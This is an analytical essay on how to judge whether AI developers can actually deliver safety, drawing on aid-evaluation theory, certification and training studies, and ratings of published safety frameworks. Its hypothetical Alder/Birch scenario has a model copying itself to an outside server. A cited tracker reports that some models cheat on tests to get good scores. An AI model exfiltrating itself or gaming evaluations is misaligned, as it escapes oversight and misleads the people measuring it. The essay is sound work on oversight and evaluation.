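# Measuring whether an AI developer can deliver safety, beyond trained staff and published frameworks

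## What safety capacity means

Safety capacity is an organisation's ability to produce a stated safety result reliably, to keep doing so over time, and to adapt when conditions change. The term is useful because AI developers mostly show the public outputs, the direct products of safety work, such as policies, staff numbers, training programmes and reports. An outcome is a change in what the organisation achieves, such as detecting dangerous model behaviour and stopping it within an hour. A company can have many outputs and very little capacity, and this is hard to see from outside.

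A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable current general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is its published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from those models. The developer usually releases a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model, the tests the company ran on it and the results. A safeguard is any technical measure or human procedure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a weapon or a rule that two people must sign off before a release. An auditee is any organisation that an assessor examines, which may be a frontier developer or, for example, a hospital that uses someone else's model.

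Suppose two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have adopted the same safety framework, put 40 people each through the same incident-handling course, and had no known accidents. At two in the morning, a model at each company starts copying itself to an outside server. At Alder, the alarm wakes an engineer who recognises it, has the access rights to cut the model's connection, and knows that nobody will punish her for using them. At Birch, the alarm goes to the mailbox of an employee who has left the company. The companies differ in who gets the alarm and what that person may do about it. An outsider could not have learned this from the framework, the number of trained staff or the accident record. They would have had to see an alarm go off, or at least ask Birch who reads the mailbox that receives its alarms.

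### From a budget to less harm

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from foreign aid, where donors paid to train officials and then wanted to know whether the ministry worked any better. *Capacity Enhancement Indicators* (Mizrahi, 2004), a literature review for the World Bank Institute, reports that most analyses of such projects from the 1980s judged the majority to be failures. A standard tool of aid evaluation is the results chain, which runs from inputs through activities, outputs and outcomes to impact.

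Alder's incident-response team is a simple, invented example. The input is a year's budget, and the activity is a course the team holds with that money. The outputs are 40 people who have finished the course and a response plan that Alder publishes. The outcome is that staff now answer alarms within an hour, which they did not do before. The impact is less harm to people outside the company than there would otherwise have been.

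Each step depends on an assumption that may be false. The course may have covered last year's alarms. The 40 graduates may lack the rights to switch anything off, or half of them may have moved to other teams by the time something happens. Alder would then have the outputs but not the outcome. It may also meet its one-hour target and still prevent nothing, if the model needs only ten minutes to do the damage. Evidence is also harder to collect for the later links. Anyone can count the first three from the accounts and the calendar, but harms that did not happen cannot be counted.

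The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) built its 2010 measurement framework around the distinction between outputs and outcomes. According to the summary in BetterEvaluation's *Evaluating capacity development*, an online guide for evaluators, UNDP counts the service provided as an output, a change in an institution's performance, stability and adaptability as an outcome, and a change in people's well-being as impact. A finished course or a new policy is therefore an output, however good it is. To claim an outcome, Alder would need to show that its staff answer alarms in time, even on a holiday weekend or after the next reorganisation, and cope when a new model misbehaves in a way the plan doesn't cover. Most measurement of capacity work, BetterEvaluation notes, still relies on anecdotes and on counts of people trained or plans written. That reliance allows isomorphic mimicry, in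 which an organisation adopts the outward form of capable organisations without acquiring their function.

Peter Morgan proposed a different set of three indicators in a 1997 paper for the Canadian International Development Agency: product, performance and permanence. By product, Morgan means the capacities that the work has developed, rather than the certificate or the plan. At Alder that would be the team's new ability to read an alarm, agree on who decides and cut the connection, whether or not anyone has yet had to do it. Performance means the substantive results of the programme, and permanence is whether the capacities last. UNDP infers capacity from how the institution behaves, while Morgan also wants to look at the ability before it shows in results. In a passage that Mizrahi quotes, Morgan complained that measures existed for inputs and for service delivery, with a "black box" between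 them where capacity develops.

### Capacity and performance

People disagree about whether measuring capacity requires looking inside the organisation. USAID's *Organizational Capacity Development Measurement* (2017), a set of recommendations for the American aid agency's staff, focuses on performance, on the grounds that capacity shows in performance and neither the donor nor the recipient wants capacity for its own sake. USAID defines performance broadly, to include both the results an organisation achieves and how well it learns, adapts and sustains itself. Its recommended index has four domains: effectiveness, efficiency, relevance and sustainability. USAID still includes measures of inputs and internal processes, but gives them a secondary role.

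Mizrahi had argued thirteen years earlier that performance indicators cannot stand in for capacity indicators. A poor result does not show which part of the organisation is weak, because the staff may be skilled and the management poor. If results are the only test, a project that half worked looks like a total failure, and the next one starts from scratch. A good result may not last, because figures improve while a project runs and deteriorate once the money stops or the foreign experts go home. Results also have causes other than capacity. A low rate of HIV infection does not prove that a government could respond if the problem emerged later, and a firm can prosper in a closed economy whether or not it can make a good product.

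USAID's broad definition solves a fair part of this problem, because an organisation that does well on sustainability as well as effectiveness is less likely to fall apart when the consultants leave. It does not resolve the HIV example, which matters most for an AI developer. USAID's examples are municipalities that prepare and carry out budgets and public bodies that advise farmers. Their work is routine, so their performance can be observed. Containing a dangerous model is more like fighting an epidemic that has not arrived, so a clean record like Birch's is weaker evidence of capacity.

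Performance therefore seems to be the right thing to measure only if something has required the developer to use the ability in question. Small alarms in daily operation may do that, or an assessor can trigger one deliberately. Otherwise, there are no harms or failures for lagging indicators to count after the event, so the assessor has to use leading indicators, which measure the condition of safeguards before harm occurs.

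### The five core capabilities

The most detailed attempt to say what is in the black box came from the European Centre for Development Policy Management (ECDPM), which ran a five-year research programme with 16 case studies, among them churches in Papua New Guinea and a tax office in Rwanda. Morgan (2006), in *The Concept of Capacity*, set out the thinking behind it. Capacity is a potential state, he writes, and relates to performance roughly as latent energy relates to kinetic. He keeps "competencies" for the skills and motivation of individuals and "capabilities" for what a group can do collectively. Five of these capabilities make up capacity, and they translate fairly easily to Alder's team:

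- The capability to act means making a decision and carrying it through over resistance. Someone at Alder switches off a model that the sales department has promised to a customer for Monday.
- The capability to generate results is the technical and logistical part: detecting the problem, isolating the model, saving the logs.
- The capability to relate means winning support, resources and legitimacy from others. The company that rents Alder its servers picks up the phone at night.
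- The capability to adapt and self-renew would show in a plan that changes after an incident the old plan handled badly.
- The capability to achieve coherence keeps specialised units working together, so that the researchers and the security staff mean the same thing by a "serious" alarm.

ECDPM's *Capacity Change and Performance* (2008) says that all five capabilities are necessary and none is sufficient by itself. Courses and written plans mostly serve the second. Morgan thinks aid agencies were wrong for years to assume that results would follow without much attention to the first. He writes that an organisation may be unable to act because it has no leader, its mandates conflict, or its founders set it up only to give the appearance of action.

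ECDPM also found that in some organisations an informal network holds most of the capacity, while the formal structure exists for symbolic reasons. Alder's real incident response might run through a chat group of four engineers that isn't mentioned in any document. A reviewer who read only the documents could then underrate Alder as easily as they could overrate Birch.

Some academics think the concept of capacity is empty because it is supposed to cover everything, and Morgan admits to a good deal of sympathy with this view. *Is Administrative Capacity a Useful Concept?*, a review of how scholars have used the term, is more favourable. It found that definitions and methods of observation vary a lot, but that one core idea has stayed remarkably stable: capacity is an intrinsic ability of an organisation that cannot be seen but explains outcomes better than the things that can. That is a respectable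 reason to keep the concept, but also a reason to be suspicious of it, since a company can conveniently claim a quality that no one can see.

Mizrahi proposes asking "capacity for what?" and "capacity for whom?" before choosing any indicator, and the word "stated" in the definition of safety capacity serves the same purpose. "Alder has strong safety capacity" is too vague to check, unlike "Alder can cut any of its models off from the network within an hour of an alarm, at any time of day." Capacity may also differ from one result to the next, so a company that is excellent at containment may be poor at judging whether a model is fit for release.

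Those two tasks probably need different kinds of measurement. In *Measuring Capacity Development*, Watson criticises the assumption that capacity follows directly from inputs, and warns that fixating on preset indicators distracts from relationships and learning. He still finds that fixed indicators work well when people can define the abilities they need precisely, have incentives to improve, and have their leaders' support. His example is the city government of Faisalabad in Pakistan, which served nearly seven million people but had no count of its staff until a four-year project built its information systems. Senior managers began meeting to review the figures, and the organisation changed, though Watson acknowledges choosing encouraging cases. Containing a model within an hour is a task that can be defined precisely, but deciding whether to release the model is much harder to define,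 and a numerical target for that decision could do more harm than good.

### What safety capacity is not

Compliance means doing what a rule requires. If Birch's framework requires a course and an alarm address, and Birch has both, it may comply with every line. Good rules can help build capacity, but people write rules for the incidents they can foresee, and the third part of the definition concerns incidents they didn't foresee.

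Good intentions are closer to safety capacity, because motivation and values are part of Morgan's capability to act, but they do not supply the other four capabilities. Birch's chief executive may worry deeply about dangerous models and still not know about the mailbox. Conversely, a company may respond very well to incidents only because its insurer insists on it.

Safety culture is an organisation's shared habits and attitudes toward risk, such as a junior employee's willingness to interrupt a launch. It is one source of capacity. Alder's engineer acted quickly partly because she did not expect to be punished. But she also needed a working alarm and the authority to cut the connection, and a healthy culture provides neither by itself.

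Luck is the hardest of these to distinguish from capacity, because over a short period both can produce the same record. A company may have a clean record only because its models have never tried anything dangerous.

Safety capacity belongs to the organisation, whereas "capabilities" in AI nearly always means what a model can do, such as write software or plan an attack on a network. A more capable model may help the organisation, for instance by reading logs faster than any person could, but it is also harder to contain. General competence is not enough either, because a developer can be extraordinarily good at training and selling models and have no ability to stop one. Morgan points out that criminal gangs also have effective capacity, which is why he ties his own use of the word to public value.

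### The organisation with one expert

Alder looked like the better company, so it should face the harder test. Suppose its staff answered all 30 of last year's alarms within an hour, but the same engineer understood and dealt with the problem in 26 of them. She resigns in June, and by August answering an alarm takes six hours.

In May, Alder met only the first part of the definition of safety capacity. It produced the stated result reliably, but it could not keep doing so, and without her it would hardly have adapted to anything new. In Morgan's terms, Alder had mistaken a competency, which belonged to her, for a capability. The case closely resembles the aid projects whose figures fell when the foreign experts went home. Morgan adds that capacity, as a potential state, can disappear quickly, particularly in small and vulnerable organisations, which is a concern for an incident team of a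 few people.

Capacity comes in degrees, as Mizrahi holds of efforts to build it, and any claim about it needs to specify a period. This answers the fair objection that the definition is too strict because every organisation depends on particular people. On the night in question, Alder would have contained the model with its engineer's help and Birch would not have, which would have mattered more than the definition to anyone the model might have harmed. But Alder had no good grounds for saying that it could still contain a model the next year.

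An assessor could have found this out in May, before the engineer resigned. They could have checked the incident log to see who handled each alarm, and looked at how the others managed while the engineer was on holiday. If the engineer never took a holiday, that would also have been informative. The assessor could also have asked one of the engineer's colleagues to work through an old incident using only the written plan.

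Suppose Alder had acted on the hint and had the engineer hand her work over to two colleagues before she left. They would probably have been slower than she was for some months. Alder's average response time would have lengthened, and anyone who watched only that figure would have concluded that the team was in decline. USAID warns of this kind of lag between building capacity and any visible gain in performance.

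## Why certificates and training records can rise while safety does not

Birch's paperwork could have improved every quarter while Alder's response times lengthened during the handover. Birch could have sent another 40 people on the incident-handling course, hired a consultant to write procedures and paid an auditor to certify them, and its alarms would still have gone to the mailbox of someone who had left. Scholars of foreign aid offer an explanation for how organisations end up like this, often without anybody lying. Their explanation is hard to test on AI developers, because there are few of them and serious accidents are rare. It is easier to test in workplace safety, where thousands of firms hold safety certificates and there are official records of their injuries.

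### How form spreads without function

*Capability Traps?* (2010), by Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, examines why many states still failed at routine administrative tasks after years of aid-funded reform. Part of the explanation is isomorphic mimicry, in which governments adopt the structures of functional states elsewhere. Their *Looking Like a State* (2012) says these structures "camouflage a persistent lack of function". A book chapter by the same three, with nearly the same title, describes a situation in which "looks like" substitutes for "does".

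Their reasoning also applies to AI developers. Outsiders reward what they can see, and a customer or an insurer can read Birch's policy and check its certificate in an afternoon. Function is much harder to see, because nobody knows whether the night engineer would cut the connection until she has to. Form is also cheaper. A consultant can write a duty rota in a week, but staffing it means paying people every night of the year, and a rule that lets an engineer switch off a paying customer's model costs money whenever she uses it. A company that adopts only the form therefore gets most of the reward for much less money. Its competitors notice and do the same, so the form spreads without the function.

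The conclusion fails if any of these steps fails. If customers could watch the night shift, or if staffing a rota cost no more than writing one, companies would have little reason to do only the paperwork. Birch's mailbox is a slightly different case, because redirecting the alarm would cost nothing. The problem there is that no outsider ever rewarded anyone for checking where the alarm went.

The people who hand out the rewards may have their own reasons not to check whether safety has improved. Pritchett and colleagues describe a dynamic in which countries and aid agencies both keep pursuing reform while rarely achieving it. A regulator who has to show progress by the end of the year might likewise settle for counting certificates. Pritchett and colleagues also warn of "premature load bearing", in which unrealistic expectations put so much stress on a young system that it gets weaker. If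 Alder gave a three-month-old incident team every duty in its safety framework at once, the team might well start filling in the forms without doing the work behind them, even if everyone had joined with good intentions.

Much earlier, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had described how such organisations work internally in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. When the structures interfere with the work, organisations let daily practice diverge from them, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They observed that decoupling lasts longer when nobody inspects closely. It can hide ability as well as the lack of it. Alder's informal chat group of four engineers works, though it would also be decoupled from the official plan.

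A policy can fail because people do not follow it, or because they follow it and it does not help. Suppose Birch's plan requires someone to test the alarm every Friday. If nobody does, Birch has a problem of adherence, which means doing what one's framework says. If an employee triggers the alarm every Friday but checks only that a message reaches the mailbox, Birch is adhering to a plan that lacks adequacy, meaning that it is not good enough to keep the risk acceptable. An assessor could find missed tests by reading the test log, but she would also have to ask who opens the message to learn that the completed tests were useless.

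### When the form comes first

An organisation often needs the form before it can acquire the function, so form without function is not always mimicry. Alder had to write its response plan before anyone could practise it. In Watson's example of Faisalabad, the city had to build its information systems before managers could start meeting to discuss the figures. The word "persistent" in Pritchett and colleagues' description allows for such cases but does not specify how long an organisation may take. Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), a mostly admiring review of their argument, highlights the point that governance quality very rarely improves fast. A plan that nobody can yet carry out is therefore weak evidence against a company in its first year, but much stronger evidence in its fourth.

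A promise made for show may also bind the company later. An engineer at Birch could cite the published policy to a chief executive who wanted to ignore it, and so could a journalist or a court. Whether this happens seems to depend on whether customers and others keep checking. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2005) examines firms in China certified to ISO standards, which cover matters such as quality control and environmental management. The firms chose how far to comply based on their own capabilities, their customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored them and the sanctions they expected. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek firms during the economic crisis, also links how strong outside pressure is to how far firms absorb the standard into their work, though it proposes that more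 pressure may not always mean more absorption.

The objection most relevant to an assessor is that a certificate may be a sign of a careful firm even if it changes nothing about the firm, because careful firms may find it easier to pass the audit or be more inclined to apply. There are now fairly good data on this.

### Certified safety systems and injuries

A management system standard lists processes an organisation should have, such as a policy, a method for finding hazards and a routine for correcting faults. An outside auditor checks that the processes exist and issues a certificate. OHSAS 18001 was the main international standard of this kind for workplace safety until ISO 45001 replaced it. ISO 14001 covers environmental management, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers organisations that develop or use AI. King and colleagues, in a Harvard working paper, point out that such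 standards specify internal practices but set no limits on the quality of what the organisation produces. A firm could therefore pass an honest audit with a system that doesn't make anyone safer.

The strongest evidence that certification does help comes from the United States. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records for 1995 to 2016 from some of the largest certification bodies with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data on individual workplaces. Roughly 300 of the workplaces were certified, according to *Prioritizing people*, a report by BSI, which sells certification. The study matched them with uncertified workplaces that, judging by their recorded characteristics, had been about as likely to seek certification. It then compared how injuries changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences.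 For example, if injuries fall from 10 a year to 6 at a certified factory and from 10 to 7.5 at its match, the estimated effect of certification is the difference between 6 and 7.5, a reduction of 20 per cent.

Viswanathan and colleagues also estimated 20 per cent for all injury and illness cases, and 24 per cent for cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries than comparable ones (a selection effect).

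Selection makes it hard to tell whether certification makes firms safer. Matching adjusts for differences that researchers can observe, and difference-in-differences removes any that stay constant. Neither accounts for a new plant manager who installs better machine guards and applies for the certificate in the same year. The fall in injuries after certification would then have happened without it.

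A certificate that doesn't make firms safer can still help a buyer choose the safer of two suppliers, if safe firms are more likely to seek it. This depends on firms being free not to apply. If a government made the certificate compulsory, careless firms would have to apply too, and it would be useful only to the extent that the audit improved them or rejected some of them.

Selection can also make certified firms look less safe. Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, analysed a government survey of 5,147 Spanish firms, of which 1,898 had the certificate. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees against 62 at the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Their rate of fatal accidents was 0.59 per 1,000 against 0.05, a statistically significant difference. This does not show that certification causes deaths,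 because firms in dangerous industries were more likely to be certified. In construction, 45 per cent of firms had the certificate, against 29 per cent in public administration and education. Within construction, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified ones 186, but the certified firms were also larger, and larger firms tend to have fewer minor accidents per employee. Certification, industry and size together explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in minor accidents.

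The Spanish and American findings are compatible. Construction firms may seek certification more often than schools do, and the more careful construction firms may seek it more often than the careless ones. I trust the American estimate of the effect more, because Viswanathan and colleagues followed workplaces over time, while the Spanish survey interviewed managers at a single point in time. The Spanish figures still show the risk of comparing a certified company with the average uncertified one.

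### What the Canadian audits add

Canadian provinces run a voluntary scheme, the Certificate of Recognition, that rewards firms for passing a safety audit. The certificate shows only that a firm passed, but the audit also produces a score. In Alberta, certified firms that bring their claim costs below a predicted target can have their workers' compensation premiums cut by up to 20 per cent. *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018) compared certified firms in Alberta with similar uncertified ones from 2001 to 2015. The certified firms had a 14 per cent lower rate of lost-time injuries, which keep a worker off the job beyond the day of the injury. Injury rates also rose as audit scores fell. McLeod and colleagues conclude that the audit effectively identifies lower-risk firms, but warn that the certificate may only have been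 a marker for good practices that would have reduced injuries anyway.

The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that construction firms in British Columbia that scored the pass mark of 80 per cent differed clearly in their injury rates from those that scored 96 or more. Six of the audit's 14 elements accounted for most of the difference. Link2Build's *Measuring the 'COR effect'*, an article for the construction industry, lists them as hazard assessment and control, training and communication, inspections, investigations and reporting, emergency preparedness, and records and statistics. An assessor who learns only that a firm passed therefore lacks much of the information the auditor had.

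The audit score is no use, however, when nearly all employers get full marks. Alberta has a separate certificate for employers with up to ten workers, and their scores caused the results for the whole scheme to cluster near 100 per cent. McLeod and colleagues found no association between injuries and either the small-employer certificate or its audit score. They suggest that an audit's validity may depend on its type and who carries it out, and mention internal auditing as one concern.

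Firm size may also matter, but the results differ between provinces. The Partnership for Work, Health and Safety, a research centre at the University of British Columbia, reported that the effect in Saskatchewan came mainly from recently certified construction firms that had fewer than 20 staff and had gone through the standard audit. In Ontario, small firms showed no effect.

In the Alberta data, lost-time injuries were 14 per cent lower at certified firms, but disabling injuries, which also include cases where the worker stays on the job with lighter duties, were only 3 per cent lower. McLeod and colleagues think part of the improvement came from firms offering more modified work. If an employee hurts his back and spends two weeks answering the phone, his injury does not count as a lost-time injury, even though it is just as serious. Lighter duties may be good for him and certainly reduce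 the firm's claim costs, but they improve how the firm handles injuries rather than prevent them.

An AI developer could produce the same pattern without dishonesty. If Birch reports only incidents that interrupt its service for more than an hour, it can report fewer incidents by restoring service faster, even if its models misbehave as often as before.

There is some evidence from Ontario that the benefit is not all reclassification. Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to ...*, examined the province's version of the scheme between 2009 and 2020, matching 346 certified firms with 310 uncertified ones. Lost-time injuries at the certified firms fell by 28 per cent relative to the change at the uncertified firms (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 37). High-impact injuries, which are presumably harder to relabel,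 fell by 20 per cent, but the interval is wide (3 to 34). Injuries without lost time did not fall. The effect appeared only in construction, and the researchers say that selection they could not measure may still explain it there.

Studies of ISO 14001 come closest to testing decoupling directly, because they separate firms that use the standard from firms that only hold the certificate. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) makes this distinction. In Ferron Vilchez's (2016) summary, firms that adopted ISO 14001 but spent little time or money maintaining their system did not differ significantly in environmental results from firms without the standard. Facilities that implemented the standard well performed better than uncertified ones, but when the study grouped good and poor implementers together, certified and uncertified facilities looked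 much the same. A customer could therefore have learned very little from the certificate alone, although the standard seems to have worked where people applied it.

Asking firms what they do may not reveal which ones implement safety well. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, found that certified workplaces reported more safety effort of nearly every kind it covered. But these were self-reports, and the survey did not test whether the certified workplaces had fewer injuries.

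### What training changes

Training records are even more loosely connected to safety than certificates are, because a course need not fail anyone. In *Capacity Development Evaluation*, a review of how aid agencies evaluate capacity development, Vallejo and Wehn (2016) suggest that training may be popular partly because its results are easy to count. They describe the link between these counts and outcomes as hard to quantify, "if not elusive". Oxford Policy Management, a consultancy that carries out capacity assessments, adds in *Problem-driven capacity assessments* (2019) that assessors use hours of training as a substitute because they can see capacity only while someone is using it.

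Donald Kirkpatrick, an American professor who wrote about training from the 1950s on, proposed evaluating a course at four levels. They apply to an incident-response team like this:

| Level | What the evaluator finds out | Evidence from the team |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether participants liked the course and found it relevant | Participants give it 4.6 out of 5 |
| Learning | What they know or can do at the end | They pass a test on isolating a model |
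| Behaviour | What they do differently at work | The person on duty reads the alarm and cuts the connection |
| Results | What changes for the organisation and for others | A misbehaving model does less damage than it would have done |

A record that 40 people attended does not measure even the reaction level. Birch could collect excellent evidence on the first two rows of the table and still fail on the third, because the alarm never reaches anyone who took the course, and more training would not fix that.

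Reviews of workplace safety training fit this picture fairly well. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson et al., 2012) considered only randomised trials, 22 of which met its criteria. It found strong evidence that training improves workers' behaviour, but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries, illnesses or symptoms. It advised workplaces to keep training people but not to expect large effects on health.

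"Insufficient" evidence leaves open whether training reduces injuries. Injuries are much rarer than unsafe habits, so a trial large enough to detect a change in behaviour may be far too small to detect one in injuries. *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke et al., 2006) accepted weaker study designs and so drew on far more data, from 95 quasi-experimental studies with 20,991 participants. It sorted courses by how actively trainees took part, from lectures and videos to hands-on practice. All the methods improved behaviour, and more engaging courses led to greater gains in knowledge and fewer accidents, illnesses and injuries. Since the comparison is largely between different studies, the workplaces that paid for hands-on courses may also have differed in other ways.

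This suggests that at Alder, a course in which engineers practise isolating a model is probably worth more than a slideshow, and that a good course may well change what they do. It is less clear how long the change would last. A worker who learns to lift properly can use the lesson the same afternoon, whereas an engineer at Alder may wait eight months for her first serious alarm. Vallejo and Wehn cite a long-running complaint that people apply little of their training at work, including a claim that only about 10 per cent of training expenditure carries over. That figure is a 1982 estimate, not a measurement, so it can't be used to discount Alder's training budget. The gap between learning and use is a good reason to ask for evidence from the behaviour row.

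Counting course completions can also make training worse. Vallejo and Wehn observe that project staff who are short of time and money often end up treating the indicators as the objective. If Alder's board asks each quarter how many people have finished the course, the easiest way to raise the number is to shorten the course.

### How far a certificate should move an assessor

A certificate's value as evidence depends on how much more often capable developers hold it than incapable ones do. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer can contain a model within an hour. If 60 per cent of capable developers and 40 per cent of incapable ones have the certificate, learning that this developer has it should raise her estimate to 60 per cent. If customers then start to demand the certificate, and 90 per cent of capable developers and 85 per cent of incapable ones get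 it, learning that this developer has it should raise her estimate only to about 51 per cent. Mimicry makes a certificate less informative as it spreads, even if the audit never gets easier.

These percentages are invented, and the workplace studies cannot supply real ones for AI, but they do suggest a modest shift. With an average difference of 14 to 28 per cent in lost-time injuries, many certified firms could still be more dangerous than many uncertified ones. The studies also concern common injuries, which give a firm frequent chances to find out that its system doesn't work. A developer preparing for an event that has never happened has no such chances, so I expect its certificate to be weaker evidence about containment than a builder's certificate is about falls from ladders.

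A certificate deserves more weight when the auditor is external, some applicants fail, and the developer will show the assessor its score for each element. If every applicant scores 100 per cent, the certificate deserves almost no weight.

A missing training record is more informative than a complete one. Suppose 95 per cent of capable developers and 80 per cent of incapable ones can show that their incident staff took a course. An assessor who starts out thinking a developer is 50 per cent likely to be capable should raise her estimate to only 54 per cent if the record is complete, but lower it to 20 per cent if there is no record. Before lowering it, she might check whether the developer's best engineers missed the course because they were busy responding to incidents.

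## What ratings of published safety frameworks measure

An outsider can learn more from a safety framework than from a certificate, because in a framework the developer has to set out what it intends to do. Several organisations now score these documents and rank the companies that publish them. Two detailed ratings come from the non-profits SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Both ratings are careful, but a company can raise its marks in either partly by rewriting a document. They also rank companies differently, which helps to explain what each one measures.

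### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing the severe risks of their models. Twelve had done so by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the frameworks for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2026). Six others, including the French company Mistral, had not.

The study's 65 criteria come from a model of risk management that draws on older high-risk industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four dimensions:

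- Risk identification is how the company looks for dangers, including ones that nobody has listed yet.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements trigger a response.
- Risk treatment is the safeguards, and the evidence that they are good enough.
- Risk governance is who decides, who may object and who checks.

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the overall score. Within a dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by their own judgement of what matters most. They gave each framework a mark of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on every criterion. A framework that doesn't mention the subject gets 0, one that covers it moderately well but with important gaps gets 50, and an exemplary one gets 100. "We may consider" gets a lower mark than "we will". One researcher gave the first marks in three of the dimensions, and another gave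 them in governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 marks, and SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind each.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and the Emirati company G42 with 24. Cohere scored lowest, with 8, and the median was 18. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

These scores are low, but Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark, taken from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. They calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. That company would score 75 per cent on governance, where the median is 20, and the researchers suggest that companies could borrow much of what governance requires from banks and airlines but haven't. It would score only 39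 per cent on risk analysis, possibly because nobody yet knows how to do the work.

Each score applies to one version of a document. SaferAI rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### How one score comes about

Meta and Google DeepMind finished next to each other in SaferAI's ranking, with 21 and 20 per cent. In the risk identification dimension, known risks count for 40 per cent of the mark, unknown risks for 20 per cent, and risk modelling (working out step by step how a model could lead to harm) for 40 per cent.

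For known risks, SaferAI averaged two marks. Google DeepMind got 75 for covering the main dangers in the research literature and Meta got 25, while both got 10 for explaining what they had left out. The averages are 42.5 and 17.5. Neither company committed itself to any process for finding unknown risks, so both got 0 there. Meta did much better on modelling, with about 40.6 against 13.4, because it had published concrete scenarios, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company. The sums are then:

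Meta: 0.4 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 40.6 = 23.2

Google DeepMind: 0.4 × 42.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 13.4 = 22.4

The totals are nearly equal, although the two frameworks have different strengths. The order also depends on the weights. If SaferAI had given known risks 50 per cent of the weight and modelling 30, Meta would have scored 20.9 in this dimension and Google DeepMind 25.3. On the published figures, that would have put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta overall by roughly half a point. Both sets of weights are reasonable, so a one-point difference doesn't show that one framework is better. The difference between 34 and 8 would remain large under any sensible weights.

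### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026, and it is still the latest edition that the Future of Life Institute lists on its website. It covers nine companies and goes well beyond frameworks. Its 37 indicators fall into six domains, some of which are mostly about what a company has written and others mostly about what it has done. The division in this table is approximate:

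| Domain | Mainly documents | Mainly conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, rewards for people who report flaws |
| Current harms | Policy on military use | Results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents and the response to them, military work |
| Safety frameworks | All four indicators, which follow SaferAI's dimensions | |
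| Existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems) | Published strategy | Monitoring of models in internal use, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance and accountability | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy | Treatment of past whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | Description of how models should behave, signatures on voluntary codes | Reports of serious incidents, lobbying on safety laws |

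The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters companies seldom publish, such as whether an outside evaluator has financial ties to the developer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. This was the first time since the index began that xAI did not answer.

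Seven outside experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. The institute provided grading scales but no fixed weights, so each expert decided which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the domains. Anthropic scored highest with a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). Meta got a D+ (1.32), Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the letters.

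Outsiders can recalculate SaferAI's scores and dispute a single mark, but they can't do this with the institute's scores because it keeps the individual grades confidential. The institute's experts can, however, respond to things that no checklist covers. Several marked companies down for deaths and self-harm that families blame on chatbots in lawsuits, even where the companies' models did well on safety benchmarks.

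Much of the evidence about conduct also comes from documents. The experts mostly read what a developer published about its tests to find out whether it tested a model for dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It left out how much companies invest in protecting their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) because companies rarely disclose this.

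Benchmarks are less exposed to this problem, since outside researchers can run them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a newer rating by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, which compares how models behave in 17 sets of tests. One set measures how often a model cheats to get a good score. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of cases, and the best model, from OpenAI, in 0.8 per cent. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions embedded in the material it was reading. A single grade for Google would hide both results. These tests also measure the model rather than the company, so a well-behaved model is no evidence that anyone at the company would respond to a warning.

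### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. The AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind clearly ahead, and AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

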